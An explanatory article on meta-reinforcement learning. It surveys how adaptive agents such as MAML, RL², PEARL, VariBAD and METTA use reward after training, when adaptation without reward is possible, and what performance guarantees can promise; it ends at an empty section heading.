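# Meta-learning and multi-task generalisation in reinforcement learning: reward feedback at test time and guarantees for unseen partners

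## Tasks, partners and the meanings of reward access

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that bring more reward in the long run. An agent trained in one setting often fails in a slightly different one, so researchers train agents in many settings and with many partners to prepare them for new ones. Most agents that adapt in this way still receive reward while they adapt, which is a problem when nobody is there to measure it. Few come with any proof of how well they will perform with a new partner.

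### From one kitchen to many

The standard formal model of a setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Ordinary RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

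In this literature, a task is an entire MDP. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef working in someone's home. The state would include the robot's position and what is in the pan, and the reward might be positive for a good meal and negative for a scratched counter. Kitchens differ in layout and appliances, the pots may be out of sight in a cabinet, and owners want different meals. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a pair of parameters, $(c_d, c_r)$, which determine the dynamics and the reward function respectively. The distinction matters because a robot can learn a lot about $c_d$ by moving around and looking, but the reward may be its only evidence about $c_r$ (what this owner wants for dinner).

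A single-task robot trains in one kitchen. Its makers can later fine-tune it in the customer's home, but Beck and colleagues point out that the original training took no account of this fine-tuning. Multi-task RL trains one policy across many kitchens and gives it a description of the current one, such as the coordinates of the stove and refrigerator. Beck and colleagues regard this as the easier problem because the robot can read the coordinates in a new home and start cooking without having to discover anything. This works only if the description is informative about the new kitchen. If each training kitchen is identified only by a number, "kitchen 41" means nothing to a policy trained on kitchens 1 to 40.

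In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the robot is not given a description of its kitchen. It trains on many kitchens to learn how to work out what kind it is in and adjust to it. This needs more training data than ordinary RL, and the resulting adjustment procedure is fitted to the training kitchens and may work badly in other kinds.

The training kitchens come from a task distribution, $p(\mathcal{M})$, and researchers usually assume that the customers' kitchens do too. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) allows this distribution to be arbitrary and entirely unknown, as long as one can draw sample tasks from it.

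### Two loops and one objective

Meta-RL learns at two speeds. The fast inner loop adapts the policy to one task. It is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered so far in that task and returns the adapted part of the policy, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The slow outer loop trains $\theta$, the parameters of the adaptation procedure. In each round of training, the outer loop samples a kitchen, the robot spends a trial of $H$ episodes there while the inner loop adapts it, and the outer loop then changes $\theta$ so that a similar trial would earn more reward. The outer loop ends after many such rounds. At test time, the robot is in a customer's kitchen and only the inner loop runs.

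In the definition that Beck and colleagues give, the outer loop maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau_K) + G(\tau_{K+1}) + \dots + G(\tau_{H-1})\,\big].$$

Here $\tau_h$ is episode $h$ of the trial, counting from zero, and $G(\tau_h)$ is its return. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the total over tasks drawn from the distribution and over the possible outcomes of a trial with $f_\theta$ doing the adapting. Returns from the first $K$ episodes do not count, so the agent can explore in them without being penalised for low returns.

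The choice of $K$ changes what the robot learns to do. With free episodes, it does better to open every drawer and look through the pantry before cooking anything, and even to take risks. With $K = 0$, every burnt meal counts, so the better plan may be to look for the utensils while a pot of water boils and to make do with a worse pan. Few-shot performance is the return after a few free episodes, and zero-shot performance is the return from the first episode, with no prior data from the new task.

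Papers use "zero-shot" in different ways, so the label alone does not show whether an agent had reward information about the new task. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation (2024)*, zero-shot generalisation rules out any fine-tuning or adaptation period. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization (2025)*, the agent infers hidden features of its surroundings from its own history as it goes along. Most people would call this adaptation, but the setting still counts as zero-shot because the agent is not retrained. "Zero-shot RL" relies on a large dataset with reward labels for the new objective, which Grigsby and colleagues say makes it unsuited, by design, to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense.

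### A new task as a hidden state

A robot in a strange kitchen can also be seen as facing the same larger problem every time, with part of the state hidden, rather than a new MDP each time. This larger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. In Beck and colleagues' version, the full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the identity of the task and $s_t$ is the ordinary state. The agent observes $s_t$, its own previous action and the previous reward, but never $\mathcal{M}$.

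POMDPs outside meta-RL generally leave reward out of the observation, but here the observation includes it because the agent needs evidence about the unknown reward function, which is part of the hidden task. Suppose that half of all owners like spicy food and half like it mild, and that a spicy dish earns a high rating from 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the robot serves a spicy dish and receives a high rating, its probability that this owner likes spice rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes' rule. Without the rating or any other clue, the probability would stay at 0.5 however many dishes the robot served.

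A good policy for a POMDP must depend on the history of observations or on a summary that keeps the relevant information. One such summary is the belief, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be in. A policy that maximises expected return given this belief is Bayes-optimal. An agent following such a policy explores only when the information is worth the time it takes to gather. For example, it opens a cabinet only if the contents could change what it does next. Computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable except in very simple problems, and much of meta-RL consists of learning an approximation from sampled tasks.

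### A partner as a hidden state

A robot working with a person in a kitchen may know the room perfectly and still not know whether that person prefers to chop or to wash up. Like an unknown task, this preference is hidden but affects the outcome, so the same mathematics applies. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) replace the distribution over tasks with a distribution over the other agents' policies in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*. Their agent keeps a belief about those policies and tries to maximise its return within a single game, while it is still finding out whom it is playing with.

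Evidence about a partner can come from watching. If a person who means to wash up goes to the sink first nine times out of ten, and a person who means to chop does so three times out of ten, then one trip to the sink moves an even belief to 0.75 for washing up, with no reward involved. Task and partner can also be unknown together. In *Making Friends in the Dark (2023)*, the teammates know the task, while the newcomer knows only that the combination of task and teammate policies is one of $K$ possibilities. (This $K$ has nothing to do with the number of free episodes.)

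Research on this kind of problem is mostly called ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with previously unknown teammates without prior coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three defining assumptions. The teammates cannot agree on roles or train together beforehand. The learner does not control its teammates' policies, though its actions may influence what they do. All of them share a common objective, even if some also have harmless aims of their own. Zero-shot coordination is the special case in which every agent has the same reward function, and researchers test it by pairing the agent with partners from a separately trained population. According to the survey, the learner in this case cannot adapt its behaviour during play, so whatever it needs to cooperate well must be in place beforehand.

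The analogy between kitchens and partners has a weak point, which is that partners react. A drawer does not move because the robot opened it yesterday. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of an autonomous car that brakes for no apparent reason. The driver behind slows down the first time, and on the next encounter overtakes without hesitation. They summarise the partner's behaviour in interaction $i$ as a hidden strategy $z^i$, which holds steady during the interaction and then changes according to

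$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the record of what happened, including the agent's own actions. So the agent's behaviour today helps to decide which partner it meets tomorrow. Xie and colleagues make use of this by training the agent on its reward across many interactions, which gives it a reason to steer the partner towards a convenient strategy. Their approach assumes that the partner's strategies are predictable enough for a compact representation to capture, and they concede that this can fail, for instance when the partner is itself a reinforcement learner.

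The analogy still works if the hidden quantity to infer is how the partner reacts, which stays fixed even as its behaviour changes. Zintgraf and colleagues take this approach by letting a partner's policy depend on the whole history of the game. They separate a permanent "character" from a "mental state" that may change at every step. But they reset the partner's memory at the start of each game. Modelling a partner who also learns across games would require a prior over learning algorithms, which they leave out because it would make inference and planning even harder.

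### Four things "having reward" can mean

Most few-shot meta-RL research assumes that reward is available both in training and at test time, according to Beck and colleagues. Either assumption can fail without the other. A robot manufacturer may not know what its customers will want, so the robot trains without task rewards and first receives them in the home. Or the manufacturer may fit its laboratory kitchens with sensors that detect scratches and water damage but cost too much to install in every house, so the reward is available in training but not afterwards. Researchers who agree that reward is available at test time can still mean quite different things by it.

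RL², a meta-RL method, uses a recurrent neural network that receives the current state, the previous action and the previous reward at every step. The network's weights stay fixed during the trial, but the reward changes its internal activations, which serve as its memory and influence the next action.

**Reward as a signal for changing weights.** Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) trains a starting set of weights. In a new task, the agent collects some experience, uses the rewards to estimate which change to the weights would raise its return, and takes a step in that direction. Without rewards, the agent cannot compute the ordinary version of this step.

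**Reward information supplied beforehand.** Behaviour foundation models, which train without any task reward, usually receive their objective as a dataset of states with reward labels. Regression on these labels produces a short vector that represents the objective and stays fixed while the agent acts. The agent receives no reward feedback, but someone has to produce the labels. Grigsby and colleagues also describe a recent variant in which the agent gathers the labelled data itself during interaction. The same regression then uses reward feedback, and the method behaves like meta-RL.

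**Reward that only evaluators use.** To certify a finished policy, Schnitzer and colleagues run it on sampled tasks and compute a bound from the returns, which does not affect the policy. Their procedure accepts any policy, including RL²-style policies that also take reward as input, so the classification depends on whether the policy receives the reward, not on whether someone recorded it. A chart of test-time returns does not show that the agent received them. For example, Ada and Ugur (2025), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that adapt to changed dynamics from states and actions alone.

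The claim that adaptive agents still depend on reward after training is about reward that enters an agent's memory or changes its weights. An objective given in advance, or a score that only the experimenter sees, neither supports nor contradicts this claim.

### What a guarantee can promise

Guarantees differ in strength. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected return over the task or partner distribution, so results can still be very poor for a few tasks or partners. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with a chosen confidence and allows a stated rate of failure. A worst-case guarantee holds for every task or partner in a stated class, however rare.

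The PAC version needs a little unpacking because it contains two probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues fix a required level of performance $B$ and call the probability that the policy reaches it on a new task the policy's safety, $S(B)$. Their certificates have the form

$$\Pr\left[S(B) \geq 1-\varepsilon\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one could be 99% confident that the robot will reach the required level in at least nine out of ten new kitchens. The remaining 1% accounts for the chance that the kitchens and test runs used to produce the certificate were unrepresentative. Even if the certificate is correct, the robot may fall short in up to one new kitchen in ten, with no guarantee of how well it performs there.

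## How adaptive agents use reward after training

A small navigation problem from Beck and colleagues illustrates what reward does after training. An agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a hidden goal on the circumference. Because it has trained on many such goals, it can already know that the goal lies on the circle and how to walk there, but not where on the circle the goal is. Suppose that there are twelve equally likely spots, that the right one gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, and that an episode leaves enough time to walk out to the circle and pass four neighbouring spots. All twelve spots look the same, so the agent can identify the right one only from the reward.

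### A weight change computed from returns

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presents MAML, a method for any model that learns by gradient descent, including image classifiers, which have no rewards. In the RL version, the loss is the negative expected reward.

In a new task, the agent runs a few episodes with the starting weights $\phi_0$ and collects the data $\mathcal{D}_0$. It then takes the step

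$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0, \pi_{\phi_0}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat{J}$ is an estimate of the expected return. The simplest way to estimate this gradient from $N$ episodes, known as REINFORCE, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla_{\phi_0} \log \pi_{\phi_0}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum over $t$ is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. Reward enters the inner loop through the return $G(\tau_i)$, which multiplies that direction.

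The outer loop practises the same step on many training tasks. For each task it collects a second batch of episodes, $\mathcal{D}_1$, with the adapted weights, and then changes the starting weights so that the adapted policies would have done better:

$$\phi_0 \leftarrow \phi_0 + \beta \nabla_{\phi_0} \sum_{\text{tasks}} \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_1, \pi_{\phi_1}).$$

Because $\phi_1$ depends on $\phi_0$, this gradient passes back through the first update. It improves $\phi_0$ as a starting point, even if $\phi_0$ performs poorly without updates.

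Suppose the reward on the circle measures closeness to the goal. The agent tries one heading 30 degrees to the left of its average and another 30 degrees to the right, and the returns are 0.9 and 0.3. Each episode pulls the average heading towards its own, the left one three times as hard, so the policy turns left. With the all-or-nothing reward, if none of the episodes reaches the goal, every return is zero and the weights don't change. The agent has learned that some spots are empty, but the update can't use this information because it multiplies each episode's contribution by its return.

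Even when the returns differ, they give a noisy estimate of the gradient, so an agent usually needs many episodes to get a usable one, and a single noisy step can make its policy worse. Finn and colleagues note that each further step requires new episodes from the latest policy. Beck and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that may touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to. But the robot can keep learning in kitchens unlike any it trained in. Given enough data, it could in principle learn to use a stove even if it had never seen one before.

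Some methods related to MAML adapt far fewer parameters. CAVIA, for example, adapts only a short vector that the policy takes as an extra input. It still updates this vector using a gradient computed from returns, so the agent depends on reward just as it does in MAML.

### Reward as an input to memory

After training, each reward changes the activations of the network in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) but not its weights. The network also receives a flag that marks the end of each episode. Its activations carry over between episodes of the same task and reset when a new task begins. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the weights to maximise total reward over the whole trial, so the network does better by using what it learned earlier.

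On the circle, an ideal RL² agent walks to the first spot and receives a reward of zero. Unlike MAML, it learns from every zero reward, because the reward changes its activations. It walks on to the second, third and fourth spots, and in the next episode it resumes at the fifth. It finds the goal in the third episode at the latest, and in the second on average. After that it goes straight to the goal.

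The design does not force the network to discover this strategy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes exploration in RL² as implicit, because the agent explores only if exploring early in a trial raises its total reward. This can make training hard when the reward comes long after the exploration that led to it. In Beck and colleagues' example, a robot can learn to cook only after finding the ingredients, but it has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can already cook. A variant called E-RL² removes one obstacle by setting the rewards of the first few episodes to zero in the outer loop, which then no longer favours quick gains in those episodes over a thorough search.

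Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They drew the chances at random and averaged the winnings over 1,000 problems. With 50 machines and only 10 pulls, RL² won 6.8 on average, compared with 5.1 for random choice and 6.5 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal when play goes on indefinitely and later winnings count for less. With 500 pulls, RL² won 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7. The same network architecture matched the Gittins approximation when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the RL algorithm in the outer loop.

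Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in small random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed competitor. Over 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,913.7 and the best competitor collected 1,973.9. They suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such an MDP, and that RL² does well because it learns to stop exploring sooner.

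Memory methods can react to a single reward, so a robot that uses one could learn not to touch a hot stove after touching it once. These methods are weaker on tasks outside the training distribution. Beck and colleagues think the robot would be unlikely to learn to use a stove if it had never encountered one in training.

### One guess per episode

The activations of an RL² network mix together everything it remembers. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, separate the question of which task this is from the question of what to do in it. Their method, PEARL, describes the task with a short vector $z$. A neural network looks at each transition $c_n = (s_n, a_n, r_n, s'_n)$ and turns it into a Gaussian distribution over $z$. Multiplying these together gives the estimate of the posterior, the distribution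 over $z$ in light of the experience so far:

$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu(c_n), \sigma^2(c_n)\big).$$

Each factor depends on its transition's reward $r_n$. In a product of Gaussians the precisions $1/\sigma^2$ add up, so one informative transition can outweigh many uninformative ones. For instance, four transitions with variance 1 have a combined precision of 4, while a single transition with variance 0.01 has a precision of 100 and so gets about 96% of the weight in the average. This is desirable if the agent has stumbled on the goal. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the product, which suits an MDP because each transition is evidence about the task regardless of when it happened.

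After training, the agent samples a guess $z$ from a standard Gaussian prior and acts for a whole episode as if the guess were correct. It then updates the posterior with the transitions it has collected and samples a new $z$ from it for the next episode. This method is called posterior sampling. Keeping each guess for a whole episode lets the agent test it properly instead of switching between several.

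An ideal posterior sampler on the circle picks one of the twelve spots, walks straight there and stays. If the reward is zero, it rules out that spot and picks another in the next episode. It needs 6.5 episodes on average and twelve at most. The sweeping strategy needs two on average and three at most, although both agents learn from the same zero rewards. The posterior sampler is slower because it always acts as if it knew the goal, and an agent that knew the goal would have no reason to look at the neighbouring spots. Beck and colleagues make the same point with a robot chef that searches for a stove along a curved counter.

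One remedy is to train a separate policy for exploration. DREAM trains this policy with an artificial reward for each step that brings the agent's estimate of the task closer to the truth, minus a small penalty per step. This reward can be computed only in training because it requires the true task description. At test time, the exploration policy runs for the free episodes, and a second policy acts on the resulting estimate. The estimate is still based on the record of those episodes, including their rewards.

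PEARL's main advantage was that it needed less training data. Rakelly and colleagues report that it used 20 to 100 times less than earlier methods on six simulated control problems. It can train its policy on old stored experience, while the inference network trains on recent experience that resembles what the agent will collect in a new task. The reduction is in the outer loop and is little evidence of how many rewards the agent needs later.

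### A belief that predicts rewards

A policy that receives the whole belief, instead of one sample from it, can plan a sweep of the circle. After four empty spots, the other eight each have a probability of 1/8, and the next spot is a good choice because it is close. *VariBAD* (2019) trains such an agent. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards and outputs the mean and variance of a task vector. The policy takes both as input, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the agent still is.

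Reward plays an additional role while the belief network is in training. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the transitions of the trial from the belief at time $t$. In Beck and colleagues' notation, with $\phi_t$ for the belief, training raises

$$\sum_t \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big[\log p(s' \mid s,a,\phi_t) + \log p(r \mid s,a,\phi_t)\big].$$

A penalty also keeps the belief from straying too far from its prior without evidence. The first term favours beliefs that capture how the state changes, and the second favours beliefs that capture what earns reward. On the circle, movement is the same in every task, so the agent learns about the goal only through the second term. After training, the agent no longer needs to predict reward to act, but it still needs to receive reward to update the belief.

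*VariBAD* tests this on a grid with a hidden goal, much like the circle problem. The agent explores almost as well as a Bayes-optimal one, and from its third episode it matches an agent given the goal from the start. Because the agent's belief is a learned approximation, this result on one small problem doesn't prove that the method finds the Bayes-optimal policy in general.

PEARL updates its belief about the task between episodes, which is too late if the task changes during one. Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, update the belief at every step. Their decoder predicts only the next state and the current reward, because predicting a whole episode would assume that the task stays the same throughout. They also replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, so that running at a given speed and running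 to a given place can form separate clusters. They score their agent from its first episode, with no unscored exploration beforehand, but it can still learn from reward during that episode because it receives reward from the first step.

### Longer memories and larger models

In-context reinforcement learning is adaptation through a model's input while its weights stay fixed. RL² already fits this description, but researchers mostly use the term for transformers, networks that can access any earlier part of a long input. A transformer can keep the record of its attempts, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, instead of compressing it into a fixed set of activations. Reward has the same role as in RL².

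Algorithm Distillation builds such a model by imitation. It trains a transformer to predict the next action in the complete learning histories of an ordinary RL algorithm on many tasks. Because the actions improve over the course of each history, the model must use past rewards and continue the improvement to predict accurately. On a new task, it generates its own history in the same way. Beck and colleagues mention that the model can learn faster than the algorithm it imitates if the training data skip some intermediate steps. For example, if the histories keep only every tenth episode, an improvement that took the original algorithm a hundred episodes takes ten in the data.

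The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is instead trained to predict the best action for a state, given that state and some earlier interactions with the same task. Someone must know the best actions during training, which is easy on the circle because the designers placed the goal. At test time, the transformer must infer the best action from interactions that include rewards. After trying several empty spots, it can still assign probability to many actions, and if it samples among them, it behaves much like a posterior sampler.

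DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) scales up the RL² approach with a transformer memory and a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It trains directly on reward, without an expert to imitate. Beck and colleagues cite it as evidence that a memory agent can learn complicated exploration end to end, though they note that this may require a carefully ordered curriculum, distillation from another agent and a very large number of samples. They also question how hard the exploration was, because AdA did not adjust its behaviour to the information it received about its current trial, whereas a good explorer should search less when few attempts remain.

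A language model can also serve as the memory agent. It receives a prompt containing its earlier attempts at a problem, each with a numerical score, and makes another attempt. The scores are reward feedback, even though they arrive as text and no weights change. Without the scores, the model would need another way to evaluate the attempts.

Long records are expensive because standard attention compares every step with every other. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, try to avoid this cost. Their agent receives the same inputs as RL², including the previous reward, but its memory is itself a small model with weights that change at every step. For each input, the agent forms two learned views, $k$ and $v$, and takes a gradient step on

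$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}}(k) - v \rVert^2,$$

so that the memory $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ gets better at producing $v$ from $k$. At the end of each episode the agent stores a short summary, and in later episodes it uses attention to look up the summaries that matter. In a trial of 10 episodes with 500 steps each, the cost grows with a figure of about 50,000, compared with 25 million for a transformer that attends to every step, leaving constant factors aside.

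METTA shows that an agent can change its weights at test time without optimising them for reward. Unlike MAML's loss, METTA's measures only how well the memory stores its input, so the agent could still compute the update if the rewards were missing, but the memory would then contain no evidence about what earns reward.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA in a maze that gives reward only at the goal, similar to a harder version of the circle. METTA covered 45% of the maze and took an average of 195 steps to reach the goal or run out of time. Two transformer-based agents, TrMRL and ECET, covered 33% and 25% of the maze and took 373 and 427 steps. TrMRL retraced exactly the same path from one episode to the next. VariBAD also improved slowly, which the researchers attributed to the rewards, because a reward of zero rules out only a small part of a large maze as the goal's location.

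On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, METTA succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task it had not trained on, and led the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. METTA's designers ran these comparisons themselves, with five training runs per method and each competitor's default settings. When they switched off the step-by-step memory updates, performance dropped sharply in the maze. It hardly changed in the Meta-World test where the agent could see its goal and only had to recognise the kind of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates started much worse and had not caught up after 25 episodes. Memory updates therefore matter most where the agent has to discover the goal. The experiment removed memory updates but not reward, so it does not measure how much of METTA's success depends on reward.

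### Learned rules that train a new policy

All the agents so far start a new task with a policy that already knows a good deal. A learned update rule instead starts from a fresh policy and trains it. In the notation of Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, one update is

$$(F_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = U_\eta(F_t, z_t, D_t).$$

Here $F_t$ is the policy, $z_t$ is the rule's internal state, $D_t$ is recent experience with its rewards, and $\eta$ denotes the rule's parameters, which the outer loop has learned. Once the outer loop ends, $\eta$ stays fixed, but the policy keeps changing as long as the agent trains.

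DiscoRL is the best-known example. It uses a neural network to do much of what a human-written formula does in an ordinary policy-gradient method, which is to turn returns into weight changes. The network outputs targets for the policy's action probabilities, along with value predictions and auxiliary quantities that its designers gave no fixed meaning, and the agent's weights are updated to move towards the targets. According to Luo and Li, the released version, Disco103, matches or surpasses human-designed methods on Atari games, on the randomly generated levels of Procgen and on the survival game Crafter.

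Other learned rules keep a hand-designed loss. OPEN, for example, uses the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm, and learns only how large a step to take, based on the gradients and how far training has progressed. Reward enters the loss and reaches the learned part indirectly, through the gradients.

These rules use reward over many more steps. On the circle, DiscoRL would start with a policy that had not yet learned to walk to the circumference or that the goal was there, so it would have to learn both from reward, as well as the goal's position. Luo and Li's navigation experiments run for between 131,080 and 1,048,640 steps, whereas an agent such as RL² or VariBAD might need a few episodes. The advantage is that the rule can train policies for problems that share little with those in its own training. The rule does not help a developer who hopes to avoid measuring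 reward in customers' homes, because every step assumes that a reward is available.

### How common reward is after training

The claim that most few-shot meta-RL assumes reward both during and after training is based on a table in which Beck and colleagues sort papers by supervision. The counts below show how many papers they list for each setting.

| Setting | In training | After training | Papers listed |
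|---|---|---|---|
| Standard meta-RL | Rewards | Rewards | No separate count; dozens of methods |
| Unsupervised meta-RL | No task rewards | Rewards | 3 |
| Unsupervised meta-testing | Rewards | None | 6 |
| Sparse-reward testing | Rewards, sometimes sparse | Sparse rewards | 6 |
| Meta-RL via imitation | Expert supervision | Rewards | 4 |
| Mixed supervision | Rewards, expert supervision or both | Rewards, expert supervision or both | 4 |
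| Meta-imitation learning | Expert supervision | Demonstrations or other data, with or without supervision | 22 |

An agent trained without rewards can still need them later. One of the unsupervised methods first learns a varied set of behaviours, each with a code $z$, and a network $q(z \mid s)$ that predicts the code from the state. It then uses $\log q(z \mid s)$ as an artificial reward and trains a MAML agent on the resulting tasks, so the agent practises adapting to rewards without seeing a real one. When a user later provides a real reward, the agent adapts in the usual way, through returns.

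Algorithm Distillation similarly depends on reward after training. It is trained by imitation, but the finished model uses rewards to adapt. PEARL appears among the sparse-reward papers because it can train with frequent, informative rewards and then adapt with rare ones. This makes deployment easier, since someone only has to register success, but PEARL still requires a reward.

Excluding work on meta-imitation learning, only six of the listed papers describe agents that adapt without reward after training. Meta-imitation learning is a large group that can also avoid reward, but Beck and colleagues treat it as a related, separate problem because an expert's behaviour stands in for the reward. The six papers assume that only the dynamics differ between tasks, so the agent can learn what it needs by observing how the environment responds. In the circle example, by contrast, only the reward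 differs between tasks.

It is therefore fair to say that most few-shot meta-RL agents use reward to adapt after training, though the evidence comes mainly from 2017 to 2022. Beck and colleagues searched the main machine-learning conferences systematically for those years and included only a selection of work from outside them. Among more recent work, METTA (2026) takes the previous reward as an input, as RL² did in 2016, and its designers compare it with RL², MAML, PEARL and VariBAD, all of which adapt from reward. DiscoRL uses more reward after its outer loop than any of them. By contrast, Ada and Ugur's 2025 agents adapt to changed dynamics from states and actions alone. These examples are too few to establish whether adaptation without reward has become more common since 2022, but reward was clearly still a normal part of adaptation in 2026.

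## When an agent can and cannot adapt without reward

The six papers in Beck and colleagues' table whose agents adapt without reward all assume that tasks differ only in their dynamics. This restriction makes sense because an agent that never sees the reward can often tell tasks apart by how the environment responds, but it cannot tell apart tasks that differ only in what they reward, whatever its memory or update rule.

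### Two tasks that produce the same history

Suppose that two tasks have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and distribution $\nu$ over starting states, but different reward functions. The agent observes states and its own actions. It never receives a reward, and nobody describes the task to it. Write $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ for its history up to step $t$. Its policy may be random and may depend on the whole history, which covers anything the agent could compute along the way, such as a belief, a change to its weights or the activations of a recurrent network. The probability of a history in task $m$ is then

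$$\Pr\nolimits_m(h_t) = \nu(s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $m$, so each history has the same probability in both tasks. The agent's behaviour depends only on its history and on chance, so its behaviour has the same distribution in both. A bigger network or longer training would not help, because the formula holds for every policy.

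The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study how an agent can learn to act well when chance picks one of $M$ MDPs at the start of each episode without telling the agent which. The agent does not know the MDPs in advance, but if it did, its belief $b_t(m)$ that it is in MDP $m$ would change according to

$$b_{t+1}(m) \propto b_t(m)\, P_m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_m(r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

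where $R_m(r \mid s,a)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$. If all the MDPs share their dynamics, the middle factor is the same for every $m$ and cancels out. If the agent doesn't see $r_t$, it can't use the last factor. If the starting states are no clue either, the belief stays where it began for as long as the agent acts.

If an agent's histories have the same distribution in every task, its expected return across tasks equals its expected return under the average reward function, $\bar{R}(s,a) = \sum_m w_m R_m(s,a)$, where $w_m$ is the probability of task $m$. The best it can do is solve the MDP with this average reward, which requires no memory or adaptation.

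### Ten pulls of two levers

A machine has two levers. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, with a coin toss deciding which is which before the first pull. The agent has ten pulls. Without reward feedback, each pull yields 0.5 on average whichever lever the agent chooses, so the expected total is 5. With feedback, the first pull still yields 0.5 on average, but the agent learns from it which lever is better and can then get 1 from each of the other nine pulls, for an expected total of 9.5.

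An agent that knew which lever pays would collect 10 over ten pulls, so the regret is 5 without feedback and 0.5 with it. Over a hundred pulls, the regret would be 50 without feedback and still 0.5 with it. Without feedback, no strategy has an expected total above 5 over ten pulls, but the agent can choose how much risk to take. It gets either 0 or 10 if it always pulls the left lever, and exactly 5 if it alternates.

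Small changes to the set-up change this result a great deal.

| What the agent has to go on | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| It knows from training that the left lever pays on 80% of machines | 8 |
| A lamp, lit once before play, marks the right lever 80% of the time | 8 |
| It sees the reward for the first pull only | 9.5 |
| It sees the reward for every pull | 9.5 |
| The paying lever clicks, and the agent sees no rewards | 9.5 |
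| Someone tells it which lever pays | 10 |

The agent that knows the odds from training scores 8 without adapting, because it treats every machine alike and is right on most of them. The argument rules out adaptation to a hidden reward, but not good performance. If nearly all training and test tasks reward the same behaviour, an agent may do well without seeing reward or learning anything about the current task.

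The click breaks the premise that observations are the same in both tasks. It works as well as a reward if the agent learned during training what a click means, but that training required someone to supply rewards. Such clues can get into an experiment unnoticed. For example, if an episode stops as soon as the agent reaches its goal, an agent that remembers where its last episode stopped knows where the goal is, even if the designer has removed the reward signal.

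The lamp and the spoken answer describe the task, giving the agent part or all of the missing information before it acts.

The argument also fails when the tasks differ in dynamics. Suppose that the left lever is stiffer on machines where it pays. Then $P$ differs between the two tasks, their histories have different probabilities, and one pull can be enough to identify the task. Here the stiffness is a clue to the reward. In research on reward-free adaptation, the reward function is more often the same in every task and only the dynamics vary, so the agent knows the goal but has to learn how to achieve it.

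### What it costs to learn about hidden rewards

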